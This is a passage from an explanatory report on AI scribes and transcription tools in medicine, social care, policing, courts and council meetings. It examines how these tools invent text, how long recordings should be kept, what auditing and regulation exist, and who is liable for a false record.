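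Deletion also leaves some privacy concerns unresolved. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state legislator, refused to sign a form that would have let her child's health provider share the audio of a consultation with vendors, including Microsoft's cloud service. She objected to technology companies receiving the conversation at all, which later deletion doesn't prevent. Patients also have to trust that companies delete the audio. Cullen (2026), in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, writes that scribe companies typically don't disclose how they handle data or who has access to it.

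The risk of lawsuits gives hospitals another reason to delete recordings and transcripts. A patient's lawyer could request either one, and *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* warns of legal risk if a verbatim transcript differs from the final note. According to IPCSG, hospitals keep transcripts long enough for doctors to edit their notes, but destroy them before lawyers would normally file a case.

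Deleting the recording to some extent protects the hospital at the patient's expense. A recording that proves the note wrong may be the evidence an injured patient needs. But doctors can reasonably fear that a lawyer will search hours of conversation for one clumsy phrase. Misrai and colleagues, who want hospitals to use transcripts to review care, accept that fear of later scrutiny could make doctors speak defensively. Goodman and Morgan suggest new legal protections, such as a period during which courts can't demand the transcripts. They also point out that a hospital may gain less from deletion than it expects, because more patients now make their own recordings.

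Patients might say less if they know the recording will be kept. In the poll for Healthwatch, 48% of adults were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, compared with 29% when discussing sexual health, 28% for mental health and 23% for domestic abuse. One patient who learned afterwards that a GP had used a scribe wrote that they would not have shared some of what they told the GP.

An abused patient who stays silent is a bigger problem than an invented sentence. But the poll covered the use of scribes, not how long clinics keep the audio, so it doesn't show that deletion makes people more willing to talk. It does suggest that clear information could help, since 63% said they would be more comfortable if they knew how the clinic used their data.

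Medicine has always managed without recordings, and a clinic that deletes its audio is no less able to replay a consultation than it was when doctors wrote their own notes. But a doctor who writes her own notes decides to include each statement, even though she may misremember. AI scribe software can add a statement that no person thought of, at a rate the hospital hasn't measured. If good studies showed that scribes' signed notes contained no more false statements than doctors' own, there would be much less reason to keep the audio.

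Together these arguments justify deleting most recordings fairly soon, but only after somebody has had a realistic chance to check them.

### Ways to keep less than everything

Several compromises would preserve some of the evidence for some of the time. They would have different effects on the invented ibuprofen.

| Compromise | What it makes possible | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the audio until sign-off | The doctor can replay the pause before she signs | Errors that she doesn't notice |
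| Keep it for about 30 days | The patient can read the note and ask for a check | Errors that come to light later |
| Link each sentence to its audio | The doctor can select "ibuprofen" and hear only typing | Sentences that she has no reason to select |
| Keep a random sample for audit | The hospital can count such errors | Individual errors outside the sample |
| Give the patient a copy | The patient can show that she never mentioned the drug | Errors in notes that patients don't read |

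Deleting recordings at sign-off leaves the fewest in storage, but if the doctor overlooks the ibuprofen, the software deletes the evidence just as the error enters the record. Misrai and colleagues propose either deleting the audio at sign-off or keeping it for a short fixed period, during which the hospital can also check a sample for quality. Only authorised people would have access, and the software would then delete the audio irreversibly. They present this as a policy argument and have not tested it.

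Abridge links the note to the transcript. Its *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* explains that the doctor can double-click the transcript passage or press a Play button to hear the original audio. If she reads only the transcript, she will see "Just ibuprofen, most days" and may become more confident in a false statement.

It is unclear how often doctors press Play, and Abridge gives no figures in its instructions. Replaying a whole 15-minute consultation would take far longer than the two or three minutes a scribe saves, so few doctors are likely to do it routinely. But listening to ten seconds of audio for each of three medicines and an allergy would take only 40 seconds. A vendor could count how often clinicians replay audio from its software logs, and a hospital could ask for the numbers before it treats the feature as a safeguard.

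The links from entries to their sources also don't last. In the nurses' version of Microsoft's scribe, the option to view an entry's source disappears once the nurse files it. A link to audio is useless once the audio is deleted.

A hospital can measure the error rate efficiently by keeping a small random sample of recordings. If auditors compared 300 randomly chosen notes with the audio and found no invented text, the true rate would very probably be below 1%. If they found invented text in 40 of 400 notes, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 7% to 13%. Listening to 400 consultations of 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, which is a lot of work, but a clinic with 100 visits a day would need to keep only about 1% of a year's recordings.

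The visits kept for auditing have to be chosen at random. Nabla's option to store individual visits can't provide a random sample, because clinicians choose which visits to store and may avoid the sensitive or chaotic ones. Misrai and colleagues recommend random selection with more weight on high-risk cases, and auditors who are independent of the doctor's managers. They would also keep the results separate from disciplinary proceedings and let doctors contest any finding. According to Goodman and Morgan, American law may already shield transcripts from lawsuits if hospitals use them strictly for quality improvement.

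Misrai and colleagues propose deleting the audio but keeping the transcripts, with patients' names replaced, so that auditors can review doctors' reasoning. They want vendors to publish word error rates for these transcripts, separately for each language and population. An auditor could use these rates to judge how accurate the transcripts are on average, but without the audio she could not check whether a particular patient said that he had refused an operation. She could therefore judge a doctor by a sentence that the speech recogniser fabricated.

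Giving the patient a copy would avoid some of these problems, since the patient can decide who hears it. But the patient has to store it safely, and people who share a phone or live with an abusive partner may be unable to. Companies that keep recordings for patients may also withdraw the service. Abridge closed its recording app for patients in August 2025, accepted requests for past recordings until the end of that year, and planned to delete all remaining data in January 2026. IPCSG advises patients to record visits on their own phones and to ask permission first, because some US states require everyone's consent.

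### What official guidance requires

In England, clinics may delete recordings but don't have to. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, issued in March 2026, advises that once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate, the recording and transcript "could be deleted" unless they are needed for longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. NHS England kept this rule when it edited the guidance in June 2026. A hospital can therefore keep a sample for audit under the guidance, though it would have to justify how long it keeps the sample and tell patients.

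The guidance also includes wording that clinicians can use to explain the scribe to patients, with a promise that the clinic will delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. A hospital that uses this wording unchanged has in effect chosen to delete every recording at that point, so it would have to change the promise if it wanted to keep samples.

Rules elsewhere also favour deletion. Atiku analysed 74 official documents in English, 13 of which deal directly with AI scribes. NHS Scotland expects automatic deletion unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep the data. Manitoba, in Canada, tells health-care providers to set retention to 30 days. The Royal Devon hospital trust in England tells patients it deletes their information automatically once the documentation is complete.

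Atiku also found that the documents are much clearer about clinicians' duty to check the note than about what they should check it against. Guidance from Australia and Manitoba, for example, leaves open whether they should use their memory, the transcript or the audio. A rule that required clinicians to check doubtful passages against the audio would also require clinics to keep the audio until they had done so.

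English patients have some control over a recording while it exists. NHS England says the right to see one's own data covers audio and transcripts, and it tells organisations to pause deletion when a patient asks to see them. Organisations normally have a month to respond. A patient who disputes the accuracy of the data can also ask the organisation to restrict its use, and the organisation must then keep the data until it has considered the request.

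These rights depend on timing. Suppose the clinic deletes the recording when the doctor signs the note on Monday, and the patient reads about the ibuprofen in a letter on Friday. She can still ask the clinic to correct the note, but it is too late to ask it to preserve the recording.

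## What has happened in social care, police, court and public-meeting records?

Social workers, police officers and council clerks now draft records with the same kind of software that doctors use. If the software adds a sentence nobody said, the chance of anyone exposing it depends largely on whether the recording still exists when someone doubts the text, and whether a person with an opposing interest has reason to check it.

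An error in a court transcript is usually easier to notice and check than one in a social worker's note of a home visit. Suppose both wrongly quote a mother as saying, "I sometimes leave the children alone at night." In court, the lawyers for both sides heard her evidence. If the sentence could affect an appeal, her lawyer has a strong reason to challenge it and can ask for the audio, since many courts record their hearings. At the home visit, only the social worker and the family were present. The mother may not see the note until the council relies on it in a dispute a year later, and by then the software company has probably deleted the audio.

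Typical arrangements look like this, though they vary from place to place.

| Record | Does the recording survive? | Who has an opposing reason to check? |
|---|---|---|
| Note of a home visit | For weeks or months | The family, but often only after the audio has gone |
| Police report | Usually, as body-camera footage | A defence lawyer, if prosecutors charge somebody |
| Court transcript | Usually, if the court records its hearings | The losing side, if it appeals |
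| Transcript of a covert recording | Usually, as evidence | A defence lawyer |
| Minutes of a public meeting | Often, if the council publishes a video | Applicants, objectors and political opponents |

### Invented text in care records

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society, published a study of social care in February 2026. Its researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, presented the findings at a webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

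In the most serious case, a tool wrote that a client had shown signs of suicidal ideation, although nobody had discussed suicide. The social worker removed the statement before filing the record, and told researchers it could have had implications later "if I hadn't checked that and it had gone into the case note" (*Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, Professional Social Work Magazine). A colleague who later read such a note might have treated the client as being at risk, or asked why nobody had acted.

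Other errors did reach the files. One interviewee had seen wrong names in a child's record, and a passage about somebody's cat, because a colleague had not proofread the draft properly. The passage about the cat was probably irrelevant conversation and not fabricated text, but it shows how little attention some drafts get. CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for social care, adds that the tools mistranscribed speech with accents and dialects in particular.

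Social workers varied widely in how carefully they checked the drafts. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the draft into the council's system. Others spent an hour on it, according to CASCAIDr, and a few spent so long going through it line by line that the tool saved them no time. Rowley, in *Scribe and Prejudice*, quotes the institute's finding that some social workers were less aware of the risks than others.

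None of the interviewees said that AI errors had got into their own records, but some had seen them in colleagues' work. One would expect this difference even if everyone missed errors at the same rate, because social workers delete the invented sentences they notice in their own drafts and can't report the ones they miss. Their colleagues will mostly notice oddities such as the cat, so the interviews probably cover few of the plausible inventions that reached the files.

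The interviews show that these errors happen and how people look for them, but not how often they happen, because nobody counted the notes. If the interviewees had produced 5,000 notes, the one known invention of suicidal ideation would be one in 5,000, but there could have been ten more that nobody noticed. Councils' own evaluations don't fill the gap, since Bruff found that they focus much more on time saved than on the quality of the records.

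### Why social workers value the tools

Most of the social workers interviewed for *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) were enthusiastic about the tools. Parker explains that social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support. Some interviewees halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. Several could finish work on time for the first time in years. Neurodivergent staff found the tools particularly helpful, and one social worker used the time she saved to talk to children about their day as well as ask the questions the law requires.

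Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that his staff had been working an average of nine unpaid hours a week. In a pilot of Magic Notes, a tool made by the company Beam, they saved up to nine hours a week on administration. Morgan has not used the time saved to give them more cases. But at another council, which bought a tool to clear its backlog, social workers saw more people and still worked long hours.

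Morgan also argues that the records have improved. His own notes became shorter and less detailed as he gained experience and had less time. Adults who grew up in care sometimes ask to read their files decades later, and a fuller account of their childhood would be valuable to them. But they would also be the readers least able to recognise an invented sentence, since they may have been too young to remember the conversation.

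Parker, an associate director at the institute, accepts that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes at least as good as those an overstretched social worker would write. The interviews can't show whether this is true, because the researchers did not compare the two kinds of note with recordings.

### What councils keep, and what they measure

Dumfries and Galloway has Beam delete its material within 90 days, and can ask for deletion as soon as the note is finished. *Magic Notes*, Newcastle City Council's entry in the British government's public register of algorithms, gives a limit of 120 days for recordings, transcripts and summaries. Both periods are longer than the 30 days common among Abridge's hospital customers, so a family that read the note promptly could still ask for it to be checked. The finished note stays in the council's case system for much longer.

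Newcastle's version of the tool transcribes with a Deepgram recogniser and uses Whisper as a fallback. The entry does not specify when the tool switches to Whisper, so a resident can't tell from it which recogniser transcribed a particular visit. The project covers up to 6,000 hours of conversation in a year.

Newcastle recognises that errors could misrepresent people, especially those with strong accents or unusual speech. It lists Beam's reported 98% transcription accuracy as one of its safeguards. If this means 98% of words are correct, an hour's conversation of 9,000 words would contain about 180 errors. An average also can't show how accurate the tool is for people with strong accents or unusual speech.

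The Local Government Association's *Using AI in Adult Social Care administration* reports that at Kingston Council in London, poor audio and conversations with little detail led to inaccurate transcripts. This limited the use of Beam's transcription tool for people with low verbal skills or reduced mental capacity. During the first trial, the tool also misrecognised names and repeated information. Beam added features to reduce these problems, and testing with these groups continued. People in these groups may also find it harder than most to dispute what the record attributes to them.

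Some councils respond by restricting where staff can use the tools. According to CASCAIDr, some authorities exclude work such as statutory assessments, decisions about mental capacity and the protection of people at risk. Others allow the tools for this work if the person consents and the social worker reviews the output. Some police forces do not allow them in meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy.

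A British experiment suggests that people care a great deal about whether a social worker checks an AI tool's summary. Jed Meers and colleagues at the University of York gave carers one of three versions of a social care assessment. The social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. When no check was mentioned, carers rated the process much lower on almost every measure. When the summary was checked, they rated the AI version above handwritten notes for transparency and for providing enough information for a fair decision, but below them for privacy and for treating the client as a person. However, a client who is promised a check can't tell whether the social worker skimmed the summary for two minutes or read it carefully for an hour.

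Better measurements may follow. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes a government tool for councils, announced in July. Its developers plan to test transcription accuracy, summary quality and bias continuously. If they publish separate figures for invented text, councils could use them to decide how much checking the drafts need.

### The officer who turned into a frog

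American police use similar software to write reports from body-camera audio. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2024) describes how Matt Gilmore, a sergeant in Oklahoma City, searched for suspects with his dog for nearly an hour. He would normally have spent another 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, but Draft One, a product of the police supplier Axon, wrote the first draft from the sounds and radio chatter his camera had recorded. Such recordings can contain long stretches of barking, wind and footsteps. Sounds like these often caused Whisper to fabricate text, though Axon's recogniser may behave differently.

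The best-known error comes from Utah, and accounts of it conflict. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* quotes Heber City sergeant Rick Keel as saying that a report described one of the city's officers turning into a frog. Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeats this version from FOX 13, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

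The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) places the incident elsewhere. Parker Sever, Heber City's police chief, told the city council in late October 2025 that he had heard the story from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan. He said that the film was a *Harry Potter* film and that he had read the report, which also included a magic book that granted wishes. Heber City began its own trial around the start of November, so the story predates the department's use of the software.

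One story probably changed as officers retold it, although two departments could have had the same strange error. Neither news outlet reproduces the police report. A police chief and a sergeant both vouch for an error of this kind, which makes it fairly credible, but it is uncertain which department, film and product were involved.

The frog is also not strictly fabricated text, because the film's dialogue was in the recording. The recogniser may have transcribed it correctly before the language model described it as something that happened at the scene. Any reader would notice the frog, but if the television had been showing a crime drama, the same mistake could have attributed a line such as "I hid the gun in the car" to a suspect, which would look like an ordinary part of a police report.

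### Checking a police draft

Draft One is designed to make officers read the text. It inserts prompts for details such as a suspect's appearance, and officers have to fill in or delete each one before they can continue. Departments can also turn on a setting that adds obvious errors to every draft for the officer to find.

The Summit County Sheriff's Office, also in Utah, used this setting during a 90-day trial with six deputies. It then decided not to buy the product, partly because the deputies saved less time once they had to read everything. Heber City had the setting switched off, and Sever had not heard of it. One of his sergeants took eight minutes to finish a report that would have taken an hour. KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026) reports that the city was using report-writing software regularly by May 2026, and that Sever said a report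 took about ten minutes.

The comparison is informal, since neither department published timings, but it suggests that officers save some of the time by reading less carefully. Planted errors are also a limited safeguard, because an officer who learns to find obvious errors may still accept a plausible one.

Sever expects the supervisor and then the records department, who both look at each report, to catch what officers miss. But neither was at the scene. Unless they watch the footage, they can catch an obvious error like the frog, but probably not a plausible remark that a witness never made.

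Defence lawyers have a stronger motive to check the reports. David Ferguson, who directs Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, told The Park Record that it would be unethical to take an AI-drafted report at face value, so lawyers would have to check basic details against the footage in more cases. He worries about the extra work for already overloaded public defenders, and said prosecutors generally rely on the evidence the police give them. Many reports never reach a defence lawyer because they don't lead to charges.

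Ferguson also worries that the draft could alter the officer's memory. People tend to absorb each other's accounts when they discuss an event, and an officer who has read the software's account may later testify to things he learned only from the draft. Josh Weishar, a Heber City sergeant, likes the drafts because they include details he would have forgotten. As with doctors, such forgetting makes it harder for him to recognise details that the software invented.

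Axon has reported studies that found no statistically significant differences between races in the completeness, consistency or word choice of its output. These studies are useful evidence about bias, but they don't give an error rate, which would help departments decide how much to worry. A product that invented a sentence in one of every ten reports, regardless of race, could pass the same test. Axon said in April 2024 that it would publish a more detailed account, but The Park Record could not find it.

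### What a first draft can prove

In the Heber City trial, Draft One logged who used it, when, and with which recordings. It did not keep the original draft, so nobody could later compare the software's words with the officer's.

On 10 October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 524, a law on police use of generative AI to write reports, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. Agencies must keep the first draft for as long as the final report and identify the footage it was based on, according to a press release from the California State Senate. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 524*, also requires the report to name every AI program used and to state that AI wrote it fully or in part. The officer must sign the report to verify that its facts are true.

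Suppose a signed report states that a man "reached towards his waistband". If the sentence is missing from the first draft, the officer added it, perhaps from memory of something outside the camera's view. If it is in the draft, the software wrote it and the officer left it in. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported the law because it would let judges, defence lawyers and auditors compare the two versions.

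The draft can't show whether the man really reached for his waistband, so the lawyer needs the footage or another witness to establish that. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative that AI alone produced, and doesn't specifically mention the transcript. If the recogniser added a threat that nobody made, the first draft would already include it, and only the recording would reveal the error.

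EFF also names Utah as a state that is passing laws on these tools. Disclosure rules alone would not help a lawyer there separate the officer's words from the software's, because the lawyer would need a saved copy of the draft.

### Courts and covert recordings

The Ada Lovelace Institute has warned about the risk to courts but has not documented a case. At the CELCIS webinar, Bruff asked how much weight a court should give a care record that may contain AI errors. Parker warns that faulty evidence could affect formal proceedings. Neither cites a judgment that depended on an invented sentence.

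Even so, a care record can easily end up in court. If a council asks a court to remove a child from home, the parents' lawyer has a strong motive to examine every note in the file. The recordings of the early visits may no longer exist by then, and the social worker may remember little beyond what her note says. Without the audio, the lawyer can raise doubts about a sentence in the note but can't settle them.

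The transcript of the hearing itself is easier to correct, but the parties will mainly check the passages that could change the result. An invented remark that embarrasses a witness may go uncorrected if it makes no difference to either side, and a person without a lawyer may not know how to ask for the recording.

British ministers are expanding transcription elsewhere in the justice system. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists Justice Transcribe among the projects in the prime minister's AI Exemplars Programme. The Ministry of Justice has also reported early results from a pilot with probation officers, who supervise offenders outside prison. Note-taking time fell by 75%, and staff rated the tool 4.5 out of 5. One officer finished the notes for ten appointments before going home, which had never happened before. These are real benefits, but neither figure measures accuracy, and an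 offender may have as little chance as a parent to see a note before somebody acts on it.

When police record people covertly, the prosecution keeps the audio as evidence and the defence has good reason to dispute the transcript. Checking the transcript against the audio can still fail, because a hidden microphone may pick up two people muttering beside a running engine, and nobody can be sure what they said. A juror who has read "we'll kill him" in the transcript may then hear those words in the indistinct recording.

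The evidence on how speech recognisers handle unclear recordings in criminal cases is indirect. Tay and colleagues found invented speech in transcripts of degraded recordings, but they did not measure what happens in a criminal case. Until forensic tests show otherwise, it would be reasonable to treat a recogniser's transcript of an unclear recording as a guess about what to listen for, and to withhold it from anyone who has not yet heard the recording.

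### Minutes of public meetings

Councils also use AI to write minutes. The British government's tool Minute has a template for planning committees, which decide whether people can build. Rumens (2025) explains that in West Berkshire's trial, the software transcribes the video of a meeting, identifies who spoke and when, and drafts minutes under the agenda's headings.

The official results are mostly about time saved. *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*, a government page, reports that in early tests Minute saved one hour on the minutes of a 60-minute meeting. A quality-assured analysis is still to come. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* describes a pilot with over 400 users in 22 councils. Some users halved their note-taking time, and transcribing a meeting cost about 50 pence. Councils gave the tool an average of 8.5 out of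 10 when asked if they would recommend it, but this score doesn't measure how many votes, promises or objections the tool invented.

Burke and Schellmann's investigation includes a Michigan researcher's count of faulty public-meeting transcripts, but this evidence is only anecdotal. Zolkepli reports more systematic figures for Whisper large-v3, with faults in 0.05% of clips from speeches in parliament and 2.9% of clips from meetings recorded with distant microphones.

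If each clip lasted ten seconds, a three-hour meeting would contain 1,080 clips. At the lower rate, about one clip in every two meetings would be faulty, and at the higher rate, about 31 in each meeting. The quality of the microphones could therefore matter more than the subject of the debate. The error rate in the written minutes could be different, because the model that condenses the transcript will drop some errors and may add others.

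Outsiders at least have a good chance of finding mistakes in records of public meetings. Open Council Network, which publishes AI summaries of council meetings, warns that the summaries can include statements the source material does not support, and advises readers to check anything that matters to them against the recordings and documents. If the minutes of a planning committee wrongly record that a developer promised to build a playground, the developer, the neighbours and the councillors who opposed the scheme all have reason to watch the video.

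Councils in the pilot also tried Minute in staff supervision and in safeguarding reviews, which concern people at risk of abuse or neglect. These records have much less protection against errors. Nobody publishes a video of the meetings, and the person the minutes describe may not have been there, so may not know what was said or that there is anything to dispute.

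## Who must check the text, and what do the rules require?

Few records have an outside reader with a motive to check them, so the professional who signs a record usually has to catch any invented sentences. Suppose an AI scribe built on Whisper adds an allergy that nobody mentioned when the speakers pause. OpenAI made the model, another company built the scribe, a hospital bought it, and a doctor approved the note. In England, Ontario and the United States, the doctor has the clearest duty to catch the error, though she rarely has figures on how often the software makes such errors.

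### What each party accepts

OpenAI accepts almost no responsibility for what others do with Whisper. It warns against high-risk uses and releases the software under the MIT licence, which provides it "as is" and excludes liability for claims arising from it. A company that downloads Whisper for free therefore can't expect OpenAI to pay damages if a transcript lists an allergy that nobody mentioned.

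Scribe companies that sell to the NHS must do more. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires suppliers to meet a clinical safety standard called DCB0129, which includes writing a safety case for the product. The hospital must meet a matching standard, DCB0160, and keep a log of hazards such as missing or incorrect information. NHS England also tells hospitals to audit their notes and collect monitoring data independently of the supplier, but leaves them to define their own measures of accuracy.

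Some suppliers run their own checks. A vice-president of Accurx, which sells an AI scribe to British clinics, says in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that the company reviews a random sample of notes every month. She gives no error rate and doesn't say whether the reviewers compare the notes with the audio.

Clinicians have the simplest duty. NHS England tells patients that people who use a scribe must check its notes before adding them to the record, and are responsible for keeping the record correct. In a 2026 letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England and the medicines regulator repeat that users remain responsible for the output. They also ask hospital boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which makes this review unreliable.

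### When is a scribe a medical device?

Makers of medical devices have legal duties that makers of ordinary office software don't. On 29 July 2026, the MHRA, which regulates medical devices in Britain, set out which scribes qualify as medical devices. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), this depends on the product's intended purpose, as the manufacturer describes it in instructions, labels and advertising.

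| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Summarises it or drafts a letter for the clinician to review | No |
| Suggests billing or diagnosis codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No |
| Produces the same kind of summary, but the maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Offers suggested diagnoses as optional "insights" | Yes |
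| Files the transcript and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

Two identical products can therefore differ in legal status because of a line on a website. A company that makes medical claims can't avoid the rules by adding a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" elsewhere.

The MHRA names hallucination as a known hazard and wants manufacturers to reduce it through design before relying on warnings. But it considers that unintended output doesn't in itself give a product a new purpose. An AI scribe sold only to summarise conversations therefore doesn't become a medical device just because it fabricates a diagnosis that ends up in a patient's file.

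The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that a summary already involves a judgement about what matters in a conversation, and that such judgements can influence treatment. It also fears that responsibility for errors and omissions will fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospitals.

NHS England previously required suppliers to hold Class I status, the lowest-risk category of device, before they could join its register, according to its *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*. Manufacturers declare Class I status themselves, and certification by an outside body starts at the next class up, IIa. The old requirement therefore never ensured that anyone independent had measured how often a scribe invented text, so patients did not lose that protection when it ended.

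Class I status did carry other duties, because a device manufacturer has to monitor its product in use, investigate problems and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The device rules place no such duties on a company whose scribe falls outside them. Under the July guidance, patients therefore lose more in error reporting than in testing.

In May 2026 the Auditor General of Ontario cited England's Class I registration requirement for scribes as an example of how to limit inaccurate notes. Eleven weeks later the MHRA confirmed that ordinary scribes are not medical devices.

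### A register of suppliers who vouch for themselves

A hospital that wants to buy a scribe can start with NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, which listed 30 suppliers in October 2026. Each supplier has submitted evidence, which NHS buyers can read, on matters such as safety, data protection and benefits in practice. NHS England checks only that the submission is complete. It doesn't endorse the products and leaves all assurance to the local organisation.

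The register saves buyers from collecting the same documents repeatedly, but listing a product does not involve testing its accuracy. A hospital that wants an independent rate of invented text will probably have to measure it itself. A large hospital could do this, but a small GP practice probably couldn't. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a preprint on scribes in British primary care, found that clinicians lack support even to verify suppliers' claims about their regulatory status.

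Reports of errors in daily use could make up for weak initial testing, but hardly anyone files them. The MHRA received five reports about scribes through its Yellow Card scheme in the year to May 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026), which summarises an investigation by the Health Service Journal. The journal looked up the 23 suppliers then on the register and found that the reporting website recognised only three. The MHRA added the other 20 after the journal asked about them.

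Five reports can't measure how often errors occur, because a busy doctor who deletes an invented symptom has little reason to fill in a form about it. The HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* announces an inquiry by England's health safety investigators, who found signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are not yet mature. They will examine harm to patients and who is accountable for safety, and expect to publish in summer 2027.

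### The national commission's proposals

The MHRA set up an independent commission on AI regulation in September 2025. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission heard from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations a year later. It proposed that new AI models start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation based on their record in real use. Manufacturers would monitor their products continuously, the public could search for safety information about a particular device, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers.

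Most of these proposals apply to medical devices, so they would not cover an ordinary scribe unless the definition of a device changes. The commission recommends updating that definition and acknowledges that regulators learn little about a product's risks when it is self-declared as Class I, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

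Its proposals on responsibility could help sooner. Contracts between manufacturers and health-care providers would set out which risks each side controls, so that frontline staff don't carry "the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Patients would also have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. The government has promised a formal response.

### Four points in a hundred for accuracy

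Ontario tested AI scribes before approving them, but the results barely affected which companies won. Supply Ontario scored each bid out of 530 points.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved companies |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| System security | 63 | 45 |
| Accuracy of the medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| All criteria, including others | 530 | 405 |

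A company needed 371 points in total and had no minimum to reach on any single criterion. The average winner would still have passed with 393 points if assessors had given it nothing for accuracy. A bidder could even have scored zero on accuracy, security and bias controls together:

**530 − 20 − 63 − 10 = 437 points**

That is 66 points above the pass mark. A company's ties to the province carried almost eight times as much weight as the accuracy of its notes.

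The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight in bid scoring and setting a minimum score for each. It also recommended live demonstrations and evidence of bias testing. Supply Ontario rejected the change in weights, arguing that bidders had already met mandatory requirements at an earlier stage, though they had passed that stage by attesting that they complied. It agreed to set minimum scores, but mentioned them in its reply only as a way to emphasise security and privacy. It will require bias test results and will "consider" live demonstrations.

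Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, said the fabricated content appeared while officials were reviewing the scribes, not while doctors were using them. This is true of the test notes, so the audit doesn't show that any Ontario patient has a false record. But the province then approved all 20 products for sale to doctors, and a product that fabricates a finding in a simulated visit can also do so in a real one.

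Doctors in Ontario may also buy scribes that are not on the list, and national regulators are unlikely to catch problems the province missed. A participant in the meeting recorded in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) said that scribes generally fall outside Health Canada's rules for medical devices.

### Voluntary standards in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally doesn't review an AI scribe that only drafts a note for a doctor to check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for administrative support, and some software for keeping patient records, from the legal definition of a device.

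A scribe that also recommends treatment needs a different exemption. HIT Consultant (2025) explains that software for clinical decisions stays outside FDA oversight only if it:

- doesn't analyse images or signals such as heart rates
- works from medical information already in the patient's record
- supports the clinician's final decision without replacing it
- makes recommendations that the clinician can independently review and understand.

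These conditions offer little protection against invented text, because software that works from the record will also use any symptom a scribe has invented.

State laws deal mainly with disclosure and consent. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The law does not cover notes for the file. A 2025 Illinois law lets therapists use AI to prepare notes from a recorded session only if they have informed the client in writing and obtained consent. The therapist remains fully responsible for the output. Neither law requires anyone to measure how often an AI scribe invents text.

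The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, may have more influence on them. In September 2025, it issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, which recommends, for example, that hospitals report AI-related adverse events to their governing board. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) explains that the commission hasn't made the guidance a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers, but that it could already affect liability. *AI governance in health care*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson, treats human review of AI that affects patients as a baseline.

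### Who answers for a false sentence?

Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a taskforce of senior lawyers has confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. A patient therefore can't sue the software if it adds a false allergy to their record, so someone else has to be responsible for the error.

In the NHS, the hospital or GP practice may well be liable for fabricated text. NHS England describes the law as largely uncharted, with few court cases to go by. But a provider can't transfer its duty of care to patients, so it may face a claim if no other liable party is identified or if the supplier has too little insurance. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier, which is easier with a clear contract. NHS England also warns that a hospital's own changes, such as custom note templates, may affect who is liable.

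American patients may find it harder to identify the responsible party. Experts quoted in Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* expect the parties to blame each other, and say that contracts may already have shifted liability between them. Michelle Mello of Stanford Law School thinks courts can resolve such disputes, but that they will be slow and their early rulings will be inconsistent, which will raise costs for everyone.

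A clinician can take the blame for an error even after noticing it. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy Londoner in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He had recently been to hospital with tonsillitis, but his GP's file said that he had type 2 diabetes and had gone in with chest pain, probably from heart disease. The file gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

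The summary came from Annie, an Anima Health tool that processes incoming documents and is not a scribe. The practice's representative said a staff member had spotted the mistakes and started to correct them, but got distracted and saved the original version. He called this a "one-off case of human error". Anima did not answer Nolan's questions. When the false diagnoses entered the file, Annie had Class I registration and the practice required human review of every document.

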